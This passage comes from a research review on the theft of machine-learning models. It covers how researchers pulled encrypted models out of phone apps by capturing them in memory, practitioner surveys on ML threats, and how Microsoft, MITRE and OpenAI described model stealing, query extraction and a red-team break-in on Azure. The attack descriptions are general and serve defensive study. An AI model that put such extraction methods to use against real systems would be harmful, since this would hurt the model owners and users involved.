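The recovery rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that models can still be extracted from 66 percent of the protected apps, as if the researchers had tested all 866. They tried 82 and succeeded with 18, or 22 percent, and most of the failures had nothing to do with encryption. The figure of 347 apps is more informative because these apps used the same models and protection as the 18. Together with the 602 unencrypted apps, they make up 949 of the 1,468, or 65 percent.

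A few developers took extra precautions. One text recognition app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it, and loaded that code only when needed. A loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them into one file and encrypted the bundle again. In both cases the researchers found the decrypted models in memory, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use them.

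One malware detector shipped with a readable model but an encrypted list of the model's more than a thousand input features, so that a thief would not know what to feed the model. The app had to decrypt the list to examine anything, and the researchers captured the decrypted list at that point.

### The price of a leaked model

Sun and colleagues write that a leaked model could cost its owner, or save a thief, millions of dollars. The only total they calculate is $772,040, for developing a face recognition model from scratch:

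| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Five engineers for a year at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
| Labelling | 750,000 images at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Computing | A year's storage and training on rented machines | $38,040 |

Salaries make up 94 percent of this total, and the researchers did not know how many people had worked on any of the models they recovered. With two engineers working for six months, the total would be $192,040. At $0.84 per image, the highest price they quote, labelling would cost $630,000 and raise the original total to about $1.4 million.

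Development cost also overstates what most thieves would save, because they could have bought a licence instead. Face++, another Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use, and $10,000 for a package covering up to 10,000 devices. A thief avoiding the fee for unlimited use would need at least five years to save a million dollars.

The owner could lose more than any one thief gains, since many companies could use the same stolen copy. SenseTime had more than 700 customers and partners and, according to the paper, revenue of $750 million in 2019. At $10,000 per customer, SenseTime would lose $1 million if 100 customers left. That is possible, but the researchers don't describe a case of it happening. They acknowledge that their financial analysis is subjective and that they lacked the companies' real figures.

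A thief also has to be able to use the model. Sun and colleagues found models that could be used directly in more than 81 percent of the apps they studied, because the models took standard inputs such as images and ran on common frameworks. Ren, Zuo and colleagues later automated the extraction and reuse of models from apps in *DeMistify*, and ran 82.73 percent of them, according to *NeuroDeX*.

### Earlier and later counts

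Sun and colleagues built on a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*. Xu and colleagues examined 16,500 of the most popular apps on Google Play in September 2018 and found 211 that used deep learning. They could determine whether 120 models were protected. Of these, 47 were obfuscated, including 23 that were also encrypted.

Their definition of encryption was looser, since it included any model in a custom format that standard software could not read. But they failed to extract any models from 140 of the 211 apps, in some cases perhaps because the developers had hidden them well. The 120 models may therefore have been less protected than average.

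*SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest repeat measurement and shares an author with the original study, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. The team ran the original study's program on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct.

| Study | Models counted | Share not encrypted |
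| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 120, from Google Play | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522, from US and Chinese stores | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | 16,500, from several Android stores | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues, duplicates removed | 3,000, from the same stores | 34% |

Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share in their own collection rose between 2020 and 2023, although comparing the three studies suggests steady improvement. Their year-by-year comparison is probably the better guide, because the three studies drew on different mixtures of apps. Sun and colleagues found a lower rate of encryption when they removed duplicates, since popular encrypted models appeared in many apps. In the later collection, removing duplicates had the opposite effect.

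Nayan and colleagues suspect that encryption is lacking because the available tools don't suit most developers. Many of the tools work only with one vendor's products, and the research prototypes concentrate on TensorFlow, which accounted for only about 7 percent of the models they collected. Speed does not explain the lack of encryption, since they decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

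They also tried to repeat the second stage on ten encrypted models and recovered none. This result is weak evidence that protection had improved. They ran into the same obstacles as before, such as apps that required a local bank account, and the extraction tool worked poorly on newer model formats. If each attempt still had the original 22 percent chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in twelve.

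iPhone apps are harder to study. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 of them by September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334. Apple's own format, Core ML, withholds the weights from outsiders and adds further protection, but this did not keep attackers from fooling the models. Hu and colleagues attacked ten Core ML models and succeeded 75 percent of the time on average. They had help from the Android versions of the same apps, according to Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*. A developer who secures only the iPhone version may therefore gain little.

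More recent papers have added defences but no comparable count. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of those on defences dealt with intellectual property theft. Sun and colleagues thought the most promising defence was to run the model in a secure area of the processor that the rest of the phone cannot read. This would address the weakness they had exploited, but the secure area has little memory and cannot easily use the graphics chip, which 54 percent of the apps with models relied on.

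One compromise is to keep only the sensitive layers in the secure area. Nayan and colleagues tested one such system, ShadowNet. They reproduced its results on the models from the original paper but could not test it on the models they had collected from real apps. Setting it up took so much work that they doubted developers would adopt it. *TZ-LLM* (2025) applies secure hardware to language models on phones. These models are much larger than those in the earlier counts.

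Huang and colleagues consider model theft from phones "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption methods and frameworks, but they don't estimate how many developers do this.

### Evidence of actual theft

All these studies measured how developers protected their models, not how often anyone stole one. A thief can download an app like any other user and unpack it on a private computer without alerting the owner. Knowing whether a model was encrypted doesn't establish whether it was stolen.

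Sun and colleagues came closest to finding evidence of theft in the licence files that suppliers issue to paying customers. They found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared, and they thought illegal use was likely. Developers often left these files unprotected inside their apps, so another company could have copied one and used the supplier's software without paying. Some of the companies may have had permission to share a licence, but an outsider would need the supplier's sales records to know.

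## Surveys and interviews with people who build and secure models

In studies published since 2020, each with between 12 and 271 participants, researchers asked people who work with machine learning for their views on model theft. Most participants worried more about other attacks, and hardly anyone mentioned model theft unprompted. Many had practical reasons for this, such as running a model that no outsider could query. The researchers asked mostly about query extraction, so the answers reveal little about how well companies guarded their weight files.

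### Interviews at 28 organisations

The earliest study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from Microsoft and drew on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Most worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, and none was a start-up. The team sought to interview the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs.

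The interviewers asked each organisation which attack on a list would affect it most. Ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data to make it misbehave. Six chose model stealing, and no other attack received more than four votes. Poisoning may have come first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting abuse within a day. A large retailer said it was concerned about theft because it ran a proprietary algorithm and "it would be worrisome if someone can reverse engineer it".

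The question was about damage, not likelihood, so an organisation could name theft as the worst attack it might suffer and still think it improbable. Each organisation had only one vote, so the results would not show if some ranked theft a close second.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems and said they lacked the tools to do so. Only five of all 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more concerned about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

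The 22 organisations that answered no may still have secured their servers. All 28 knew Microsoft's standard process for building security into ordinary software, although they followed it to different degrees. A company could have guarded its weight files well and still answered no because it had no defence against poisoned data or suspicious queries. Ten also relied on machine learning services from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Where the supplier owned the model, a theft would mainly have harmed the supplier.

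The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. In the introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lack the right tools, but in the results section the count is 22 of 25. The larger number may include the three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The votes for the worst attack and the entries in the table of industries each add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, perhaps because the team counted one organisation twice. The discrepancies hardly matter, since the two proportions are 89 and 88 percent, and theft would still be in second place with one vote more or fewer.

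### What practitioners knew about attacks on models

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. They asked about four attacks, which did not include model theft. They had chosen the four after a pilot study in which 41 practitioners and 32 students described, in their own words, the threats they knew. Presumably few of those people had theft in mind, since it did not make the list.

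About a quarter of the 83 respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks, even though the questionnaire briefly explained each one. Nearly two thirds called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more about attacks and defences than the rest. Boenisch and colleagues had introduced the survey as being about security and privacy, and they suspect that some people gave the answer that seemed expected. Respondents with more years of machine learning experience tended to know more, but a higher degree or a larger employer made no clear difference.

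Theft came up in a set of 15 interviews that Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) held at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They also approached two multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. They date the interviews to 2019 but also write that COVID-19 forced them to hold them online, so 2020 seems more likely.

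One participant, who worked on computer vision, said their company could put its models on Android phones but "we don't want anybody to steal our models". The company had evidently considered the exposure that Sun and colleagues measured in thousands of apps. The participant, who had reported no security training, also described query extraction accurately, saying that someone could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and try to build a model from them.

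Other participants were less specific about how a thief would get the model. One was "very much concerned" about people stealing models and training data but named no method. When the researchers labelled each passage of the interviews by topic, a breach of the company's code came up seven times, six of them together with model stealing. Participants also answered questions about attacks on models by talking about passwords, access keys and break-ins.

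Bieringer and colleagues see this blurring of the two kinds of security as a sign of limited understanding, but leave open whether companies should treat them separately. A password does not stop a paying customer from extracting a model through queries, but ordinary security is the main protection against weight theft, so the participants had a point there.

Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack machine learning systems. One had "a hard time imagining" what an attacker would gain. Four thought the risk was the responsibility of someone else, such as a client or another team.

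### A survey of 139 practitioners

Mostly the same researchers then ran a larger, anonymous survey. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 139 people at organisations in at least 26 countries. The two largest groups worked in health care and IT security. About a third worked for organisations with more than 500 employees, and 22 percent for organisations with fewer than 50. About 35 respondents were academics without industry experience.

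Respondents first described the most pressing security challenges in their daily work, before the questionnaire had named any attack. One person mentioned model stealing, seven mentioned poisoning, and three mentioned evasion. Seven answers referred to protecting intellectual property, which could mean models, data or software. Ordinary security, such as controlling user access or avoiding flawed open-source code, came up 35 times, and concerns about data 52 times.

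The next question was whether respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four had, or 17 percent, and they described the most severe case:

| What they described | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

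None of the five clear attacks on machine learning was a theft. Two of the five, both evasion cases, may have been accidents. They involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, by contrast, employees of a partner company who were labelling training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work.

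The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none had happened. The wording may have steered people away from theft, because copying a model does not circumvent it. Seventeen of the 24 had experienced more than one incident but described only the worst. The owner of a model may also never notice that someone has copied it, whereas bad predictions attract attention.

### How relevant practitioners considered theft

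Grosse and colleagues then described several attacks, without naming them, and asked how relevant each was to the respondent's work. Their description of model theft covered only query extraction. They also invented a threat, a poisoned data set that would delete the model after training, to check that people were not agreeing with everything.

The table compares the average ratings with the votes in the Microsoft interviews. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. Inversion reconstructs training data from a model, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in that data.

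| Attack | Votes for the worst attack (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Average relevance (Grosse and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | 10 | 2.37 |
| Model theft | 6 | 1.71 |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 |
| Inversion | 4 | Not asked |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Evasion | 2 | 1.99 |
| Invented threat | Not asked | 0.26 |

Theft came second in the interviews but tied for last among the real attacks in the survey. These results are compatible, because a company can consider an attack the most damaging it can imagine and still see it as remote from its daily work. The survey's ranking is also uncertain. Only poisoning scored clearly higher than theft, and the gaps between theft and evasion, backdoors and membership inference could be due to chance. The survey also showed everyone the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first and theft last, and Grosse and colleagues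 suspect that respondents tired as they went.

The averages are hard to interpret. Respondents chose one of four steps from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or answered that they did not know or did not understand the scenario. Grosse and colleagues do not explain how they converted these answers into numbers. The invented threat had an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) of 1.85, which is impossible if all answers were scored from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. Some answers must have been scored as negative numbers, presumably those of people who gave no rating. The 1.71 for theft therefore mixes people who thought it unimportant with people who had no opinion, and does not correspond to any step on the scale.

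The written explanations are more useful. Forty-five people explained why theft was relevant to them and 40 why it was not, so opinion was fairly evenly divided among those who gave a reason. Two researchers sorted the explanations independently and counted only the labels on which they agreed. These were the most common:

| Why theft is relevant | Mentions | Why theft is irrelevant | Mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
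| Loss of intellectual property | 8 | Does not apply to our use of the model | 13 |
| Harm to the business in general | 5 | Outsiders cannot query the model | 7 |
| Gain for competitors | 5 | Hard to do | 4 |
| Financial loss | 4 | We soon replace the model | 3 |
| Easy to do | 4 | The attacker would gain little | 3 |

People who mentioned financial loss were thinking of what they had spent. One wrote that "it costs a lot of money to train giant networks". Another feared that competitors could match the company's results with minimal effort. All the harms in the table fall on the model's owner, and misuse by the thief is not among the common reasons. That is understandable for a model that forecasts sales or sorts medical images, which would be of little use to someone who wanted to hurt people.

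Some reasons for dismissing theft are better than others. A company that offers no API is safe from strangers copying its model through one, though its weights could still leak. One respondent argued that outsiders would lack the specialist knowledge to interpret the model's output. Lacking that knowledge may stop a casual thief, but a competitor in the same industry would probably have it.

Frequently replacing a model helps only if copying it takes a long time. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues took minutes, so a thief could copy each new version. Three people gave a reason related to how they deployed the model. One of them expected the model to run on customers' devices, where an attacker would know it anyway. An attacker would not need to extract such a model through queries, because its weights would already be exposed.

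### How much access outsiders have

To find out whether outsiders can query companies' models, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They compared the access companies allowed with the access academic papers assumed. A third of the respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28 percent for companies with more than 1,000. About half already had models in use. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

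Companies tended to allow either a good deal of access or none. In 33 percent of cases, third parties could submit queries and see the answers but could not access the model or its training data. In 25 percent, they had no access. Three quarters of respondents said third parties could not access the model itself, and 8 percent said it was public.

Of the systems, 35 percent fitted the usual assumptions of query extraction. In about another 10 percent, outsiders could see the model's outputs but could not submit their own queries. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied extraction under those conditions.

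They also asked how many queries an outsider could submit, and compared this with the number required by the attacks in 40 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues had reviewed:

| Number of queries | Attacks that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
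| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic papers assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Of the 40 attacks, 35 need at least 100 queries, but only 29 percent of respondents allowed that many. More than half said outsiders could submit fewer than 100 or none. Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

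Among respondents who allowed any queries, about a third set no limit, which allows enough queries for even the most demanding of the 40 attacks. Even a low limit may not protect a model. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a few dozen queries can be enough to copy a simple model with few inputs if the API returns confidence values. In the 2023 survey, 27 percent of respondents worked with data that had only 10 to 100 features. Some of their models might have been just as easy to copy, but the survey did not ask about confidence values. The researchers had planned a question on them but dropped it because people who tested the questionnaire found it too specific.

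The survey may also have missed the most likely attackers, because Grosse and colleagues counted clients as part of the company rather than as third parties. The 35 percent therefore excludes systems that only paying customers could query, and the true share of companies exposed to query extraction is probably higher.

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders noticeably less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may determine how much access outsiders get. A company that sells predictions has to accept queries, even if its engineers understand the risk well.

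### Ignorance or fair judgement

Some people were unconcerned because they had never heard of attacks on models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through Upwork, a platform for freelancers. They left security and privacy out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people with a special interest in them. Nearly half the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, only one had ever put a defence in place, and none monitored models for attacks.

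Several participants had assumed that security concerned only the data. One had heard of security problems with data but not "at model level". Another considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

Their training helps to explain this. Employers' security courses covered passwords, phishing and access to code and data, but not attacks on models. No participant had come across the subject in an online course, and those who tried to read academic papers found them hard to understand or apply. Clients and managers rarely asked for protection against these attacks. The one participant who had received a task explicitly involving them worked for a defence contractor and saw them "all the time".

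The 2022 survey offers some evidence that people worry more once they know more. The 40 respondents who had taken a course on attacks against machine learning gave theft an average rating of 2.35, compared with 1.44 for the other 99. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers scored people who gave no rating. The untrained group's answers varied more than a four-step scale allows, so some of the 99 probably had no opinion about theft rather than a low one. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are also uncertain, because people who are already worried may be more likely to take a course.

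Respondents from IT security companies were significantly more concerned than others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference, but not about theft. This group had only 15 members, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in concern about theft.

The most recent study adds little on theft. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They asked the eight with experience of neural networks what an attacker might do to one. Five chose poisoning, two evasion, and one reverse engineering the model to extract information. Each person apparently gave only one answer, since the answers add up to eight, so the other seven may also have thought reverse engineering possible.

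Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but they measured concern by asking whether machine learning was "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone can agree with that without worrying about attacks. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two hacking exercises. Twelve solved the first and none solved the second. The exercises involved manipulating training data, so they did not test what students knew about model theft.

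Many practitioners had probably also judged their own situation correctly. The second most common reason for dismissing theft in 2022 was that outsiders could not query the model, and a year later more than a third of a larger sample reported that this was true of theirs. Many companies also had less to lose than the term "model theft" suggests. Almost half of the respondents in 2023 fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model was public, a thief would gain only the fine-tuning.

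Both explanations are probably right, for different people. Low concern about query extraction was reasonable at a company that allowed no outside queries, even if its engineers had never heard of the attack, but harder to justify where outsiders could submit unlimited queries. Grosse and colleagues measured concern about theft in one anonymous survey and access in another, so they could not tell whether the unconcerned respondents were the ones with closed systems.

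### Who took part

Most participants were volunteers, who probably knew more than their colleagues. Nine people looked at the 2022 questionnaire but declined to fill it in because they felt they did not know enough, had not come across the topic or did not find it relevant. Boenisch and colleagues expected their unpaid survey to attract people who were already interested. Awareness in industry may therefore have been lower than these studies suggest.

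Most participants came from Europe and North America, and all of them reported on their own practices without an outside check. Three of the studies share the same two lead researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

None of the studies reports interviewing anyone at a frontier developer, although someone at one could have answered one of the anonymous surveys. Most participants worked at ordinary companies that built or adapted models for their own products, and their reasons for dismissing theft do not apply to a company that sells access to a frontier model. Such a company has to let strangers query the model, and its competitors know how to use a copy. The company may replace the model within months, but a thief could keep running the old one for misuse.

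## How developers described the threat from 2018 to 2022

While most practitioners gave model theft little thought, a few large organisations were publishing descriptions of it. Microsoft's security specialists saw a stolen model mainly as something an attacker could study to fool the original. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, worked with Microsoft on a public catalogue of attacks, which classed theft as a loss of intellectual property. OpenAI worried about people misusing its language models and withheld the weights of GPT-2 and then GPT-3, but did not mention theft when explaining these decisions.

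### Microsoft's list and its security reviews

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed 11 ways to attack a machine learning system and six ways it can fail without an attacker. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, drafted the list in 2018 and revised it after consulting staff across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, because they wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to use the same names for the same problems.

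The fifth attack on the team's unranked list was "model stealing", which the team defined as recreating a model "by legitimately querying the model". That definition covers query extraction but not weight theft. The last entry came closest to describing a break-in. It covered attackers who exploit flaws in the software a model depends on, but did not mention copying the weights.

The team also noted whether each attack broke the usual rules of access. Model stealing did not, since the attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries like any other customer. The team stressed this because developers and lawyers reading about the attacks tended to think of familiar ones, such as copying data out of a company's network. The team asked whether US computer crime law would apply to attacks on shared model libraries and who would be liable, but it raised no such questions about model stealing.

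Also in November 2019, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) turned the list into guidance for Microsoft's security reviews. Microsoft grades security flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. Marshall and colleagues rated model stealing as important for "security-sensitive models" and moderate for all others. They rated targeted data poisoning, backdoors and the most serious kinds of evasion as critical, and called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Apart from ordinary software flaws, whose rating varied, the only other attack rated as low as moderate was a dishonest supplier recovering non-personal training data.

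Marshall and colleagues did not define "security-sensitive", but their examples were models that detect spam, malware and suspicious network traffic. A thief could study such a model to learn how to evade it. By this standard, stealing a spam filter would be more serious than stealing a translation model that had cost far more to build. A company concerned mainly about its investment would probably have ranked the two thefts the other way round.

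They advised three measures against model stealing:

- return as little detail as honest customers need
- answer only complete queries in the expected format
- round the confidence values

Marshall and colleagues gave weak advice on rounding. They did not specify how many decimal places to keep, although they cited Tramèr and colleagues, who had found that light rounding did nothing to stop some attacks. They recommended limiting query rates to counter a different attack, the reconstruction of training data, though such limits would also slow down someone copying a model. They did not suggest looking for suspicious query patterns, even though Juuti and colleagues had published their detector the year before.

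The guidance left protecting the weight file to Microsoft's standard process for securing software. Marshall and colleagues thought it was still easier to break into the software beneath a model than to attack the model itself, so they had good reason to insist on ordinary security first. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that all Microsoft engineers building machine learning systems now had a guide to the threats to consider before launch. They did not report whether the guide had changed what any product returned to customers.

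### The threat matrix

In October 2019, the market research firm Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks on AI would involve poisoned training data, model theft or inputs designed to fool a model. A year later, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quoted the forecast as a reason to act. The forecast is poor evidence about theft, because its single figure covers all three kinds of attack and theft could have been a tiny part of it. Microsoft added that it had seen a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but gave no numbers.

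In its post, Microsoft introduced the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, which it had compiled with MITRE and 11 other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on company networks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new system. Each column of the matrix lists the methods attackers use at one stage of an attack, such as gaining entry or removing data.

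Unlike Microsoft's earlier list, the matrix covered both routes to theft. One entry described using a model's API to copy its behavior, and another described taking models or data from insecure storage. The compilers classed both as "Stolen Intellectual Property". They also listed the usual ways into a company's network, such as phishing, stolen passwords and contractors' access.

They applied the same label to someone who collects data similar to a company's own and uses it to replicate a private model. Taken literally, this would make a competitor a thief even if it had never queried the model or entered the company's network.

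The compilers warned that the matrix was not a way to rank risks, and they did not yet prescribe defences. For model stealing, they were considering advising developers to report confidence scores with fewer digits, which Microsoft already recommended.

They did, however, collect examples. The *Case Studies Page* that accompanied the matrix describes eight, and in three of them someone took the target model's file or trained a copy on its outputs:

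| Target | How they got a copy | What they did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Collected the scores that the filter left in email headers and trained a copy on them | Worked out how to get malicious emails past the real filter |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation | Trained an imitation on the services' translations | Found inputs that made Google and Systran produce wrong or vulgar words |
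| An internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business | Found the model file and training data through a valid account | Prepared inputs that fooled the live service |

In all three cases, the attackers used the copy for evasion. This agrees with Microsoft's statement in its launch post that stealing a model is "not the end goal of the attacker" but leads to evasion. But the attackers were all researchers and security teams who had chosen to demonstrate evasion. A competitor who copied a model to avoid paying for it would be unlikely to submit a case study. The examples therefore show that a copy helps with evasion, but they don't show that most thieves want one for that purpose.

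### Tools and red teams

Software for testing such attacks appeared alongside the lists. In 2018, IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. It dealt mainly with evasion at first, but its developers later added attacks that copy a model through queries. Microsoft followed in 2021 with Counterfit, a free tool that also includes such attacks. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) describes the kinds of model Counterfit can attack, including those that process tables or images and those that examine Windows programs. A developer could use either tool to test how easily someone could copy a model through its API, but not whether an intruder could reach the weight file.

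Red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, could test that. In the Azure exercise, staff from the company's red team and machine learning security team combined an ordinary break-in with an attack on the model. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what may be the same exercise, in which the target was a model that decided which physical machine would run a customer's software. The red team started with a valid password, assuming a real attacker could get one by phishing. It found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the code that collected it, which was enough for the team to build its own version of the model.

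The two accounts differ on whether the team found the model file or rebuilt the model from its data. In both accounts, permission to read the right files was enough. The team did not need to send the model thousands of queries, so the advice to round confidence values would not have helped.

MITRE's AI red team fooled a commercial face identification service without stealing anything. It trained a stand-in model on public data and used that model to design a pattern that made the service misidentify a person.

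### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI was considering a different problem, whether to publish its weights at all. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared the model could be used to write misleading news, impersonate people online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

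The announcement did not present GPT-2 as a commercial secret or discuss how someone might steal the withheld weights. OpenAI expected others to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In May it published one with 345 million weights, partly because it believed many others could already train a similar model. In August it released a version with 774 million weights. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Two researchers published a replica of the full model before OpenAI released the original in November. They had gathered similar training data by following OpenAI's public description, then adapted an openly available model called Grover.

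Better security at OpenAI would not have prevented this replica, because its makers needed neither the weights nor access to the model. The threat matrix included it among its case studies but noted that it was not model extraction.

Guarding a model against theft and withholding it to prevent misuse can also call for different decisions. OpenAI gave the unreleased full model to four research organisations, which studied its possible use by terrorists, its biases, how convincing its text was and how easily software could detect that text. This was a reasonable way to learn about misuse, but each additional copy gave thieves another possible target. OpenAI published a legal agreement to help other organisations share models in the same way. Its posts described no technical protection for the shared copies.

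### GPT-3 and the API

With GPT-3, OpenAI chose to sell access instead of publishing the weights. When it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the choice:

1. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights.
3. An API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

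OpenAI limited access to approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deception or spam. In a later comment to NTIA, OpenAI quoted its first and third reasons for the decision.

Theft was not one of OpenAI's three reasons, but it would have undermined two of them. A thief with the weights could have run GPT-3 without paying OpenAI, and the company could not have cut that person off. OpenAI therefore had commercial and safety reasons to guard the weights, though its announcement did not discuss them. Its second reason, that the model was expensive and difficult to run, suggests why theft may have seemed less urgent, since a thief would also have needed costly computers and the skill to use them.

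The API also created an opportunity for query extraction. A competitor who has to pay for each answer may want to imitate the model, which would be unnecessary if they could download it. OpenAI's launch post did not mention this risk. Carlini and colleagues later extracted the last layer of Ada and Babbage, two models that OpenAI offered through the same API.

### Intellectual property and other concerns

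The wording of these documents shows what each organisation thought it might lose. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* refers to "proprietary" models and stolen intellectual property, as if describing a trade secret. Microsoft's guidance describes the model as a component that attackers can take away and examine. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a capability that should spread slowly, whoever supplied it.

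Intellectual property was therefore the main concern for some, but not all, of those who considered model theft before 2023, when governments and leading developers began to connect it with national security. Loss of intellectual property was the most common reason that practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues gave for taking theft seriously, and much of the academic research also treated theft mainly as an intellectual property problem. Microsoft, however, based its 2019 rating on whether a model was security-sensitive and wrote in 2020 that theft led to evasion. Another Microsoft guide, *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling*, mentions both motives, noting that a thief could use a copied model to prepare evasion attacks "or just as it is".

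Concern about misuse also predated 2023. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that a capable model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it was considering the publication of models rather than their theft. Microsoft and MITRE had described how an intruder could steal a model, but they had in mind models such as spam filters, which are of little use for harming the public. Recognizing theft as a public danger required combining the two arguments, and none of these documents did so.

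### The frameworks in 2026

Microsoft's list and threat-modelling guidance are still online and still carry the date November 2019. For severity ratings, the company's companion page for triaging AI security flaws now points readers to a newer document, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which was online by late 2024. The newer ratings depend partly on whether Microsoft classes the model or data as confidential, general or public:

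| Attack | 2019 guidance | Newer classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model stealing | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate | Critical if the model is confidential, important if general, low if public |
| Reconstructing training data | Critical for sensitive or personal data, otherwise important | Important if the data is confidential, moderate if general, low if public |
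| Data poisoning | Critical if targeted, otherwise important | Critical if the model affects other users, low if it affects only the attacker |

Microsoft now ranks copying a confidential model above reconstructing confidential training data, reversing its 2019 order. It also now bases the rating for copying on the secrecy of the model's architecture and weights rather than on the model's purpose. Copying a confidential translation model would therefore rate as critical even if nobody had a reason to evade the model. These ratings still apply only to attacks that work through the model's answers. If someone takes the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft assesses the flaw under its ordinary rules for leaked information.

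The threat matrix had become MITRE ATLAS by December 2021. MITRE still maintains it, now with monthly releases, and is planning an AI agent that will draw on it (MITRE, 2026). The current version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) explains query extraction in more detail than the matrix did and suggests that attackers use it to avoid paying for each query. Its entry on collecting data sets no longer describes replicating a model from similar data as theft.

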